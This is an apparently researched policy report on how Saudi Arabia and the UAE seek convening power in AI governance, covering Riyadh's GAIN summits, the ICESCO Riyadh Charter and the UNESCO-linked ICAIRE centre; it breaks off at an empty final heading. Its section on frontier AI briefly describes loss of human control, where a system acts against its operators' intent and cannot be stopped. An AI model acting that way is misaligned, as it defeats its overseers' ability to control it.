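# Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the contest to host global AI governance

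## What is convening power in AI governance, and why do Saudi Arabia and the UAE seek it?

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are Gulf monarchies that want to host the meetings where governments, UN bodies and technology companies discuss rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The Saudi government held its Global AI Summit in Riyadh in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and the city has an AI ethics centre with ties to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The UAE works more through UN bodies and is due to host the main intergovernmental AI summit in 2028.

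Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has a company at the frontier of AI development. The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN figures reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). That leaves roughly 10% for all other countries. A state in that position can still buy chips, fund companies and pass laws at home. It can also host international meetings on AI governance, though people disagree about whether hosting gives a state influence over the rules or only a better reputation.

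### Four levels of convening power

Diplomats use the term "convening power" for the ability to bring the parties that matter together and to shape what they discuss and sign. The term is loose. *The World's Bank* (2020), an evaluation of the World Bank's record as a convener, found no common definition of a convening initiative and wrote its own, based on bringing relevant actors together "to act collectively". Drawing in part on 210 interviews, it defined success by what happened afterwards, not by attendance. Participants could reach a shared understanding, meaning that their positions or attitudes shifted. They could also negotiate changes to standards, policies or financing, or set up funds and programmes to carry those changes out.

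For AI it makes sense to count the full hall, since that is what hosts advertise, and to separate control of the agenda from control of the wording. That gives four levels:

1. Attendance: the host gets people to come, and they include people who can speak for the governments and companies that matter.
2. Agenda: the host decides, or helps to decide, which subjects get time.
3. Text: the host shapes the wording that participants agree to.
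4. Conduct: governments or AI developers then do something they would not otherwise have done, such as pass a law or hold back a model.

Later sections assess each Saudi and Emirati venture against these four levels. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A government can host a summit that many ministers attend while others draft the declaration, or it can draft a declaration that nobody acts on.

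The best-developed account of how a host gains influence, beyond getting people to attend, comes from research on the people who chair negotiations. In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, the political scientist Jonas Tallberg argues that talks among many states go wrong when agendas overflow, when parties hide what they would accept and so miss deals that would suit them all, and when nobody can speak for the group to outsiders. States therefore have a chair manage the agenda, broker compromises and represent the group. This gives the chair private knowledge of each party's limits and control over procedure, which other delegations lack. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg 2006) lists the procedural powers, which include setting the order and frequency of sessions, choosing the format of the agenda, granting the right to speak and summarizing the results.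 When a meeting ends with a summary by its chairs instead of a negotiated text, whoever writes the summary has a good deal of freedom in describing the results.

Most earlier writers on the European Union's rotating presidency disagreed. They often quoted Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the EU Council's legal service, who called the office a responsibility without power, because a presidency has no formal right to propose laws, inherits an agenda that events disrupt, and is expected to be neutral. Tallberg answered with six case studies from 1999 to 2002. He picked presidencies whose governments held views at one end of the range, because a chair's influence can't be detected if it wants what the average member wants, and he concluded that they did steer outcomes their way. His standard of proof, which is also useful for the Gulf, is whether the result would have been different with another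 government in the chair. An active chair and a successful meeting are not enough to show influence.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI summits. Unlike EU presidencies, they have no fixed voting rules and produce no binding law. The host therefore has more freedom to set the programme, but a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it.

Conduct is the hardest level to reach. Brookings' *The world needs better convening that fosters collective action*, a commentary on the World Bank evaluation, argues that many organisations can hold a conference but few can bring about change through one, though conveners stand to gain reputation and stature. Even a strong convener can lose influence. The World Bank influenced its large multi-donor funds while it was helping to design them, but once the funds were running, their own governing bodies took over, and the bank had a vote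 on only 6 of 24. The evaluators also found that convening worked better where the bank had expertise and worked on a subject for years. A summit that moves to a different country each time gives each host only one turn, so hosting it does not provide that continuity.

### AI ethics and frontier AI safety

The agenda a host can influence matters as much as how much influence it has. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass harm from such systems. That harm can come from misuse, for instance if someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or from loss of human control, where a system acts in a way its operators did not intend and cannot stop. Tanner and colleagues recount that the UN's scientific panel, in its first report in July 2026, found that the capacity of AI agents (systems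 that carry out tasks on their own) for software work was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind.

The "frontier AI safety" agenda deals with those risks. It covers a fairly small set of technical questions: how to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, how to keep thieves from copying it, when a developer should stop, and who must be told when something goes wrong. The people who can act on the answers work for a few developers and the governments with authority over them.

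"AI ethics" is broader and mostly concerns systems already in use. It covers fairness, privacy, transparency and human rights, and addresses problems such as a hiring program that marks down women's applications or a police camera that misidentifies a passer-by. Any ministry or employer that uses AI can act on it. Both agendas call for testing and human oversight, but a government can endorse every ethics text and still have no position on whether a company should withhold a dangerous model.

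Ethics is also an easier subject to host, because every state has a stake in it and no powerful guest has to give up a product. A third agenda, capacity-building, is easier still. It means helping poorer countries with skills, computing power and institutions. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's 2026 meeting on AI governance. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A host whose main guests are governments therefore has a reason to give catastrophic risk less time, whatever its own views.

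### Where governments discuss AI rules

The AI summit series is the forum most closely concerned with frontier safety. It began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva next in 2027 and the UAE in 2028. Riyadh's similarly named Global AI Summit is a separate event. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from before the Paris meeting, describes a series with no formal structure that depends heavily on each host's ability to organise quickly and extract promises. It credits the early summits with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI and with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on severe risks that companies made at Seoul. It also warns that later hosts might know less about the subject than Britain did.

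Their main argument for protecting the series was that no other forum specialised in the most capable systems. That was fair in January 2025 but is less so now. In June 2026, France seated executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the UN's scientists now cover some of the same topics. The summits are also becoming less separate from the UN. Switzerland will hold the 2027 summit with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, the news agency ANI reported in *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026).

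The UN track consists of a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, member states promised to create both, and the General Assembly set them up in August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve until February 2029 and publish an annual assessment of the evidence. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, have declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the science.

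The forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share good practice in order to serve the UN's development goals and close digital divides. All 193 member states may take part, and the co-chairs counted delegations from 163, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, but the Dialogue does not yet have a mandate to meet after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* argues that the UN's advantage over its rivals is legitimacy, because it remains the only platform open to every country.

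UNESCO is the main forum for AI ethics. Its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, and the agency also allows institutes that member states set up and fund to operate under its auspices.

None of these three venues can make binding rules. The summit declarations and company commitments are voluntary, the Dialogue exists for discussion, and UNESCO's text is a non-binding recommendation. Rules with legal force come from legislatures, as with the EU's AI Act or SB 53, a California law that requires public reporting from developers of frontier models. So a host that wants to change conduct has to persuade others to use their authority. Hosts also face more competition than they did a few years ago. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hopes to base in Shanghai,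 and the United States has gathered 24 signatories for Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

### Who acts for the two governments, and what they want

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), created by royal decree in August 2019, runs both the kingdom's AI policy and its summit. It answers directly to the prime minister, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was already SDAIA's chairman when it published its *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020). He has since become prime minister, so he is now both the authority's chairman and the official it answers to. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, was the public face of the cabinet's decision to name 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence.

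The UAE divides responsibility for AI among several offices. Omar Al Olama is the federal minister of state for AI, and Omran Sharaf is the foreign ministry's assistant minister for advanced science and technology. Their offices jointly wrote the country's international AI policy of October 2024, according to SceneNow's *UAE Cabinet Approves Official Stance on Artificial Intelligence Use*. The emirate of Abu Dhabi, which holds most of the federation's oil wealth, has its own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to direct research and investment. Outsiders who want to know the Emirati position on a given risk may have to consult more than one office.

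Both governments are open about the economic motive. The UAE Legislation's *UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists its aims as global leadership in AI, a position as an innovation hub, and a more diverse economy. Alghamdi spoke in Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, of making the kingdom a global platform and building a prosperous economy on data and AI, and Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President* reports that he praised the crown prince's wish to raise the country's global standing. The other stated motive is a say in rules that larger powers would otherwise write. Cabral's *UAE's new international AI policy aims to prevent misuse of technology* (2024) reports that the Emirati policy provides for the UAE to take part in international forums. Al Olama went further in Economy Middle East, saying that the country was already helping to define the standards for AI. Analysts writing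 about middle powers in general, not about the Gulf, put more emphasis on self-interest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes these states' support for multilateral bodies to enlightened self-interest, and the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, argues that they benefit because great powers now have to court them. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), which examines 327 policy documents from four bodies including the African Union and the G20, argues that convening the debate can itself be a source of power for those without the technology. Switzerland gives similar reasons for hosting. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) cites a role in shaping the debate and a stronger reputation as an innovation hub. The UAE's interest in hosting also extends beyond AI. Abu Dhabi will host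 the 2029 annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and the World Bank (2026) described that agreement as a sign of growing international confidence in the UAE.

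## What has Riyadh's Global AI Summit produced?

The Global AI Summit, or GAIN, has produced dozens of agreements with technology companies and a few texts on AI ethics. Little of the summit has dealt with catastrophic risk. Most public information about it comes from SDAIA's press releases and Saudi newspapers that repeat them, so the figures for attendance and agreements are largely the organiser's own.

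### The 2020, 2022 and 2024 editions

SDAIA held the first summit online on 21 and 22 October 2020. The government launched its National Strategy for Data and AI on the opening day, according to MEED's *Saudi Arabia signs agreements focusing on artificial intelligence*. The commercial results were memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to work together and are usually not binding. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia signs MoUs with IBM, Alibaba and Huawei on AI* (2020) covers three of them. Alibaba was to help with smart cities, and Huawei agreed to train Saudi engineers.

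Two further agreements, with international bodies, were about development. The kingdom and the World Bank announced a partnership to bring AI to poorer countries (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia and World Bank to bring AI to developing nations*, 2020). SDAIA also signed a memorandum with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose secretary-general, Houlin Zhao, took part by video. The announcement (Business Wire, 2020) was vague about the work but raised the possibility of a framework for comparing how ready countries are for AI.

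Opening the 2024 summit, SDAIA's president, Alghamdi, said that discussions at the first summit in 2020 had led to the creation of a UN-affiliated advisory body on AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *GAIN Summit Kicks off in Riyadh Under Patronage of Saudi Crown Prince*. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had already announced his plan for such a body in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020, four months before the first summit. He appointed its members in October 2023.

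The second summit ran from 13 to 15 September 2022 and was much larger, though the organisers' attendance figures differ. Saudi Gazette's *AI Global Summit concludes in Riyadh with over 10,000 participants* (2022) gives about 10,000 people from 90 countries. SDAIA's closing release, PR Newswire's *The Global AI Summit Wraps Up in Riyadh* (2022), gives more than 15,000. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia's Global AI Summit*, a consultancy's briefing for industry, lists the eight subjects on the programme: smart cities, capacity-building, healthcare, transport, energy, culture, the environment and economic mobility.

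The organisers counted more than 40 agreements at the 2022 summit, the largest of which were investments. The state-owned Saudi Company for AI put about $207 million into a joint venture with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and the oil company Aramco announced a $250 million "Global AI Corridor", as Carrington Malin (2022) reported in *SCAI invests in $207 SenseTime JV; Aramco's $250m Global AI Corridor*. Malin writes a trade newsletter on AI in the Middle East and is one of the few regular observers of the summit outside the Saudi press.

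The 2022 edition also produced the summit's first governance texts. Ministers from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental group based in Riyadh, signed the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration, a general promise to use AI for the benefit of people and nations and to address humanitarian problems in the field. The Digital Cooperation Organization (2022) named eleven signatories: Bahrain, Cyprus, Djibouti, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. None of them has a frontier AI developer. On the same day, SDAIA published the kingdom's AI Ethics Principles, a practical guide for people who build and use AI systems, according to AAP's *The 2022 Global AI Summit Begins* (2022).

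The third GAIN summit ran from 10 to 12 September 2024. SDAIA's closing release, PR Newswire's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action to Guarantee AI Innovation* (2024), reports more than 30,000 delegates, 450 speakers, 150 sessions and 80 agreements. Microsoft's Saudi business agreed to develop Arabic language models with SDAIA, and IBM agreed to set up a centre for generative AI. A deal with the chip designer NVIDIA covered 5,000 graphics processors, which are used to train and run AI models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Concludes GAIN Summit in Riyadh with Local, Int'l Agreements*. SDAIA also presented ALLaM, its Arabic language model.

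The 2024 summit produced more varied governance results than the 2022 summit. SDAIA opened draft guidelines on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) for public comment. It announced work with the ITU on a global framework for AI readiness, an idea first suggested in 2020, and signed the agreement that placed Riyadh's AI ethics centre under UNESCO's auspices. It also launched the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World. SDAIA said the summit's "key output" was the need for governments to take global action so that AI develops for the good of humanity, but it cited no document in which governments promised such action.

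The Saudi communications ministry announced its similarly named "Riyadh Declaration" on inclusive AI at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, not at the Global AI Summit (MCIT, *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI*, 2024).

### The Riyadh Charter

The charter has wider government backing than anything else to come out of GAIN. It was the project of ICESCO, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, a rough equivalent of UNESCO for Muslim countries with 53 member states. In December 2022, nearly two years before the Riyadh launch, ICESCO's Executive Council approved an outline for a charter on "Artificial Intelligence and Metaverse" and told the staff to draft it, according to ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for a conference of education ministers in Muscat.

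Experts worked through scenarios of future AI for the charter at two workshops in September 2023. ICESCO then presented the project in Riyadh in May 2024, at a "GAIN Assembly" connected with SDAIA and the UN's advisory body on AI. It consulted officials and specialists from 23 Asian and Middle Eastern member states in Muscat in July, and others from Africa and Latin America in Rabat on 29 and 30 August. AlMalik, ICESCO's director-general, launched the charter with SDAIA at the summit on 11 September. ICESCO credits SDAIA with an "invaluable contribution" to finalising the text, but does not say what SDAIA changed.

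All 53 member states later approved the charter at an Executive Council session in Tunisia, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025), which cites the Saudi state news agency. ICESCO and SDAIA, the charter's publishers, confirm the approval and the number in their *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), a reprint in an American academic journal. The council's original decision had also foreseen approval by ICESCO's General Conference, a step that neither account mentions.

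The reprint's abstract also states that Islamic scholars have widely endorsed the charter, citing a May 2025 session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists. The endorsement looks weaker given AlMalik's roles at that session. He presented the charter, and according to ICESCO (2025), he was also the session's rapporteur and chaired the committee that drafted its decisions.

ICESCO justified a new charter by criticising the existing ones. In its view they claim to be universal but ignore local culture, they are too general to apply, and they treat public and commercial uses of AI alike. Its own charter was to rest on Islamic values and keep to ICESCO's fields of education, science and culture. The 2024 paper divides the principles into four groups:

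- Overarching principles: relevance, resilience and "precautionary prudence", which means introducing AI cautiously to avoid unintended harm.
- Design: human dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity.
- Conduct: the virtues that developers and users should have, such as wisdom, competence and reliability.
- Governance: human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and ways for people to obtain redress and compensation.

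The paper also presents "truth and authenticity" as the charter's main innovation. This principle would require AI to contribute to knowledge, a stronger requirement than transparency about how a system works.

When ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement in December 2025 to put the charter into practice, ICESCO (2025) gave a different list of principles: fairness, privacy, safe and reliable operation, transparency about how a system reaches its results, accountability, humanity, and benefit to society and the environment. These match the seven headings of the Saudi AI Ethics Principles that SDAIA unveiled at the 2022 summit. Truth and authenticity is missing, as is precautionary prudence. The most likely explanation is that SDAIA brought the charter into line with Saudi domestic guidance while working on the final text. If so, the kingdom helped shape the wording. The change also removed much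 of what ICESCO thought distinctive about the charter from its headline principles, and those that remain are about as general as the ones ICESCO had complained about.

Neither list contains a principle about highly capable or uncontrollable systems. The principles of human control and reliability would apply to them, as to any AI system, but ICESCO's 2024 paper does not discuss systems that resist control, the use of AI to make weapons, or tests for dangerous abilities. The paper names the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 among its inspirations, and one of those principles, which calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks from AI, could have served as a model.

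There has been little follow-up, and no dedicated body monitors whether states apply the charter. Its closing recommendations include an annual conference of ministers, a consortium of public, private and non-governmental organisations, and training and digital literacy programmes. The December 2025 agreement provides for joint initiatives between ICESCO and SDAIA. ICESCO has also launched an Islamic World AI Index in Baku. An SDAIA spokesman, Majid Al-Shehri, said there that the index would turn the charter's principles into indicators of countries' readiness for AI and progress in adopting it, according to Leaders MENA. A government could score well on such an index by using more AI, regardless of how it handled the risks.

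### The postponed fourth edition

SDAIA announced in November 2025 that the fourth summit would run from 15 to 17 September 2026, again under the crown prince's patronage, as Arab News reported in *Saudi Arabia's AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit* (2025). This time the summit had a partner, HUMAIN, the kingdom's state-owned AI company. The organisers promoted the event from a pavilion at the mobile industry's annual congress in Barcelona. GCC Business News described an ambition to make the kingdom "a global hub for AI decision-making" in *GAIN showcases Saudi Arabia's AI vision at MWC Barcelona 2026* (2026).

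On 6 August 2026, less than six weeks before the summit was due to open, SDAIA moved it to 7–9 September 2027. According to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026), SDAIA said the summit's international partners had jointly asked for more consultation on the programme because AI was developing so quickly. SDAIA did not name the partners. No independent report gives another reason, and Malin's newsletter noted the change two days later, in *SDAIA moves Global AI Summit to 2027* (2026), without explaining it.

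War in the region is an obvious alternative explanation. It had already disrupted other events that spring, including a World Economic Forum meeting in Jeddah and LEAP, a large Saudi technology conference that moved from April to the end of August. Arab News' *World Economic Forum postpones Jeddah meeting amid Middle East conflict* reports that LEAP's organisers also spoke of consultations with partners, so similar wording had already accompanied a wartime postponement.

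But the timing fits badly. LEAP went ahead in Riyadh and ended on 3 September, twelve days before GAIN was due to open. The organisers claimed nearly $15 billion in investments and agreements, according to MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Concludes with Nearly $15 Billion in Investments, Agreements* (2026). SDAIA's chief strategy officer spoke at DeepFest, the AI event held alongside LEAP, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *DeepFest Highlights Saudi Arabia's Next Phase of AI Adoption on Third Day* (2026), and UNESCO held a forum in the week first set for GAIN. Houthi attacks did lead organisers to postpone Riyadh's main investment conference, as Jain and Essaid (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia postpones FII conference in Riyadh after Houthi attacks*, but those attacks came in October, two months after SDAIA's decision.

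SDAIA may have been telling the truth. It also said the new date would give technology leaders, policymakers and international organisations more chance to take part, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SDAIA Reschedules Fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027*. That could mean too few senior guests had accepted for 2026, though this is a guess.

Whatever the reason, the delay weakens GAIN's main structural advantage. Unlike a host in the AI summit series, SDAIA can return to the same subjects and partners every two years, as it did with the ITU. The gap between the third and fourth editions will now be three years. The new date also puts GAIN in the same year as the Geneva summit and a year before the UAE's.

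### GAIN at the four levels of convening power

SDAIA's summit draws a large audience that includes ministers, ambassadors and officials of UN agencies, but it is doubtful that it also includes the people who matter for frontier AI. David Wood, a British futurist who attended in 2024, lists some of the prominent speakers in a blog post from the first day, *A disruption in the international AI landscape?* (2024). They include the chief executives of Accenture and Qualcomm, Google Cloud's global managing director, and the president of Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models. Microsoft sent a deputy general counsel, Antony Cook, who opened the second day with a talk on AI governance. Wood's list and SDAIA's closing release include nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Asharq Al-Awsat's account of the opening ceremony lists royals, ministers and company executives,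 but no foreign head of government.

Many of the companies attended as suppliers. The heads of two AI chip makers, Groq and Cerebras, impressed Wood, and both used their talks to describe partnerships with Saudi institutions. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, cited plentiful energy, a good business climate and a location close to three continents as reasons for investing in the kingdom. A company with those motives has a reason to attend whether or not it wants to discuss rules.

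The summit's reputation is harder to judge than its size because SDAIA writes much of what others publish about it. *Global AI Summit* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes GAIN as "the leading platform for advancing the global discussion on AI". A national contact point submitted the entry, and the same phrase appears on SDAIA's event website, so the description is not evidence of the OECD's own opinion.

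SDAIA's control is firmest over the agenda, since it runs the programme itself. The summit's name, GAIN, includes a place for severe risks. The N stands for "Now, Next, Never", and "AI Never" is supposed to cover how to avoid a future that nobody wants. Advanced AI came up at the 2024 summit. The opening show followed the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks, and then of superintelligence, which promised a small boy that it would be his best friend. The boy replied by singing John Lennon's "Imagine". Boston Consulting Group, a partner of the event, published a paper on AGI's concepts, potential and uses in industry, according to Zawya's *Boston Consulting Group unveils comprehensive evaluation of artificial general intelligence* (2024). In a discussion of why chatbots make things up, Amr Awadallah of the software company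 Vectara predicted AGI by 2028.

The summit seems to have lacked a serious discussion of how such systems could cause mass harm. Wood thought several of the governance speeches repeated points without making progress and showed little appreciation of catastrophic risk. He already took that risk seriously, and he was writing after the first day, before the main governance panel. But SDAIA's own report of that panel, PR Newswire's *Global Dialogue on AI-Led Innovation, Governance, and Impact on Humanity* (2024), does little to weaken his criticism. The speakers, from IBM and Huawei among others, called for a global governance code, wider access to networks and AI services, and better public understanding of AI ethics. PR Newswire's *Global AI Summit 2024 continued to transform data and AI landscape* (2024) records a session on the last day about explainable AI, methods that help people interpret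 a model's predictions, with a speaker from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. That session was the nearest thing to technical safety work. If SDAIA's account of the postponement is accurate, its partners now want more say over the programme, which could widen it, but SDAIA has not said what they asked for.

GAIN has produced two texts, the 2022 declaration and the Riyadh Charter. Tallberg judges a chair's influence by whether another host would have got a different result, and for the charter the answer is mixed. ICESCO would probably have produced a charter anyway, since its council ordered the work in 2022 without any link to the summit. But that charter might not have carried Riyadh's name, and the Riyadh Charter's match with SDAIA's seven principles suggests that the wording would have been different. Saudi influence over the wording is therefore plausible, though among states that have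 no frontier developers to regulate and on a subject where few of them disagree.

The evidence that the summit has changed what anyone does is weakest in governance. ICESCO and SDAIA say the charter has been followed by agreements, training and an index, but they cite no law that a member state has passed because of it. SDAIA's deepfake guidelines and ethics principles are domestic documents that it could have issued without a summit. The parties to the commercial agreements committed to more in practice, though they may only have used the summit to announce them. SenseTime got a partner with $207 million, and SDAIA arranged for 5,000 NVIDIA processors.

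## What can Riyadh's UNESCO-linked AI ethics centre do?

The International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh can carry out research, train people, advise governments and hold meetings, but it has no power to make rules. It is a Category 2 centre, an institute that a member state sets up and funds, and which works under UNESCO's auspices without being part of UNESCO. UNESCO's rules give that status a more modest meaning than Saudi newspapers have, which have presented it as an appointment to lead the world on AI ethics.

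### How a Category 2 centre works

UNESCO's *Integrated Comprehensive Strategy for Category 2 Institutes and Centres*, which the agency's General Conference adopted in November 2013, sets out the basic rules. A centre that works only within its own country does not qualify. One or more member states propose a centre, and UNESCO's director-general studies its feasibility at their expense. The Executive Board, a smaller group of elected member states, considers new proposals once every two years and makes a recommendation to the General Conference, where every member state has a vote. If the conference approves, the director-general signs an agreement with the host government.

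The host, not UNESCO, pays a centre's running costs, including those of UNESCO staff who attend its board. UNESCO accepts no liability for the centre, but may hire it for a particular project or lend it expertise. If funding runs out, the director-general gives the sponsors six months to find more and can then propose ending the centre's status.

Each centre's governing board meets every year, appoints the director, and approves the budget and the programme. UNESCO must be a full member of the board. For example, UNESCO's *Draft Agreement* of 2025 for an oceanography centre in India gives one seat to a representative of the director-general, alongside the host government and any other member states that ask to take part. The director-general may give an opinion on the choice of director but cannot veto it.

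Agreements could last up to six years under the 2013 rules, but newer ones last eight. The Executive Board decides whether to renew them after an evaluation that UNESCO manages and the centre pays for. Nigeria's delegation to UNESCO attributes the use of independent experts to a revised strategy of 2019. UNESCO recently commissioned consultants to evaluate Iceland's training centre for developing countries. They recommended renewal, and the two sides signed an agreement running to 2034, according to GRÓ Centre's *GRÓ‘s status under the auspices of UNESCO renewed until 2034* (2026). If ICAIRE's agreement of September 2024 also lasts eight years, its first renewal will fall due in 2032.

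UNESCO therefore has some control over a centre but rarely uses it. Between renewals, it receives a report every two years and has a seat on the board. Under the Indian draft, evaluators check only whether the centre contributes to UNESCO's programme and does the work described in the agreement, not whether it can disagree with its own government.

In return for its money, the host can use UNESCO's name. The Indian centre may put "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its title and UNESCO's logo on its documents and website, but it loses both rights if the agreement lapses. This is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement for an institute that wants foreign ministries to respond to it.

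The name does not give a centre any of UNESCO's authority. A centre is legally separate from UNESCO, so neither the organisation nor its member states have to follow the centre's reports and guidelines. Its staff may attend relevant UNESCO meetings as observers, when invited and at their own cost. Any joint publication with UNESCO has to pass the agency's normal review. If ICAIRE wrote a model AI law, it would only be advice until a parliament or UNESCO body adopted it.

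The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana is also a Category 2 centre and is four years older than ICAIRE. Slovenia proposed it, and UNESCO (2019) set out the steps towards its approval: a technical mission in January 2019, a favourable view from the Executive Board, and a draft resolution for the General Conference that autumn. IRCAI covers AI in general, while ICAIRE specialises in ethics, so the Saudi description of ICAIRE as the first Category 2 centre dedicated to AI ethics can be correct. The two centres have the same formal standing, but IRCAI is based at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a scientific research institute, whereas ICAIRE grew out of SDAIA.

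### From the cabinet's decision to a statute

Saudi Arabia submitted its proposal to UNESCO in March 2022, with support from Kuwait and Oman, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia unveils International Center for AI Research and Ethics*. The cabinet approved the centre on 25 July 2023, while talks with UNESCO were still going on, and gave it legal personality and financial and administrative independence. A week later, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Include AI Center under UNESCO* reported that the government had asked SDAIA to complete the talks and prepare the documents.

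UNESCO's General Conference granted ICAIRE Category 2 status in November 2023 (Saudi Gazette, *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status*, 2023). The agreement between the Saudi government, UNESCO and ICAIRE followed on 10 September 2024, the first day of that year's GAIN Summit. In August 2026 the cabinet approved a statute for the centre, and the official gazette published it.

Some Saudi accounts overstate what these steps mean under UNESCO's procedure. Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center* says the cabinet decision of July 2023 confirmed UNESCO's designation, but UNESCO, which alone could grant that designation, had not yet done so. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* goes further, claiming that UNESCO's members had "selected" Saudi Arabia "to lead the global AI ethics agenda" by approving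 ICAIRE. The Category 2 rules contain no such role. The draft resolution for Slovenia's centre welcomed the proposal, approved the centre and authorised the director-general to sign an agreement, but it gave Slovenia no leading role. UNESCO has more than 100 Category 2 centres, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*, and their hosts all went through much the same process.

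The 23-article statute gives ICAIRE four functions, as summarised in MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center*: supporting AI research and development, encouraging awareness and discussion of AI ethics, providing recommendations, and building capacity. Within these functions, it may publish technical reports, sell consultancy, open offices abroad, join international organisations and sign agreements with foreign bodies. Its work is meant to cover all UNESCO member states, a broader scope than the emphasis on Arab countries that Saudi Gazette described in 2023.

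Middle East AI News called the statute a procedural step, which seems right, since ICAIRE had already been at work for three years. But the statute does settle the scope of the centre's work, and nothing in the four functions rules out frontier AI. ICAIRE could fund research on how to test models for dangerous abilities, or offer poorer countries' regulators a course on the subject, without a change to its mandate.

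### Who controls ICAIRE

ICAIRE's legal independence means it can sign contracts and manage its own accounts. It is much less clear that the centre could act against SDAIA's wishes.

SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, chairs ICAIRE's board. Akhbaar24, a Saudi news site, reports that the board is responsible for plans, internal rules and financial oversight. Under UNESCO's general rules, the board of such a centre also appoints its director. Alghamdi signed the 2024 agreement for the Saudi government when he was already chairman of the centre, which was also a party to it. Riyadh Daily names only him and Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, as signatories. *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies that came from a national contact point, lists SDAIA as the responsible organisation.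 The crown prince chairs both SDAIA and the cabinet that approved the centre's statute.

Close ties to a government are normal for a Category 2 centre. The Indian centre, for instance, is part of a government ocean-information institute and can sign contracts only through it. But an ethics centre may have to judge its host government, which an oceanography school seldom has to do. If ICAIRE's researchers criticised a Saudi government system, their report would go to a board whose chairman also runs SDAIA. ICAIRE made the kind of statement one expects from a government press office when UNESCO's forum on AI ethics came to Riyadh in September 2026. It declared that hosting the forum confirmed the city's "advanced standing" in AI governance, according to Hassan (2026), in *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*.

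The statute lets ICAIRE accept donations, grants, bequests and endowments and charge for its services, so it might earn income from outside the Saudi state, which could make it slightly less dependent on the state. The published accounts of the statute give no budget, so there is currently no way to check whether it has such income. A large state budget would help ICAIRE do more but would also make it more dependent on SDAIA's goodwill.

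### What ICAIRE has done so far

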